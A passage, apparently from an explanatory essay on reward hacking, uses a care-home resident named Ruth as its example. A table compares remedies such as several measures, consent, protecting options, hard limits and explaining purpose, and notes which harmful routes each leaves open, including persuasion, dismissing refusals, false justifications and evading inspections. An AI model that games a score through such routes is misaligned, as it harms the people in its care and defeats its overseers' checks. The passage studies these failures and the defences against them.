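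Explaining the purpose leaves the most to judgement. A carer who understands why Ruth's freedom matters might find her coat and boots and walk round the garden with her until she is ready to come in, without needing a rule that lists that option. But a carer or program with poor judgement could use the same explanation to justify keeping her in, and it would be harder to show that they had broken a rule.

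### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Route closed | Route left open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures, later outcomes, counting people who leave | Sedation with visible costs; transfers | Refusing difficult applicants; influencing the answers | A proposal for chatbots, with no trial |
| Changing the measure or stopping in time | Restriction that someone notices early | Slow or hidden harm | Proof under strong assumptions; informal argument |
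| Treating the count as evidence | Harmful shortcuts the designer never pictured | Anything the designer accepted | Small simulations |
| Asking, and accepting a refusal | Restriction the person objects to | Persuasion; dismissing refusals as confusion | Proofs in simple games |
| Protecting options | Locked doors, even without complaints | Trivial options; false beliefs; losses to people left out | Proofs and small simulations |
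| Limits no score can buy out | Listed actions, whatever they would earn | Unlisted actions; false justifications | A proof; nursing-home inspections that show evasion |
| Explaining the purpose | Obvious misreadings of the score | A bad purpose; reciting without understanding | Experiments on language models, none in care |
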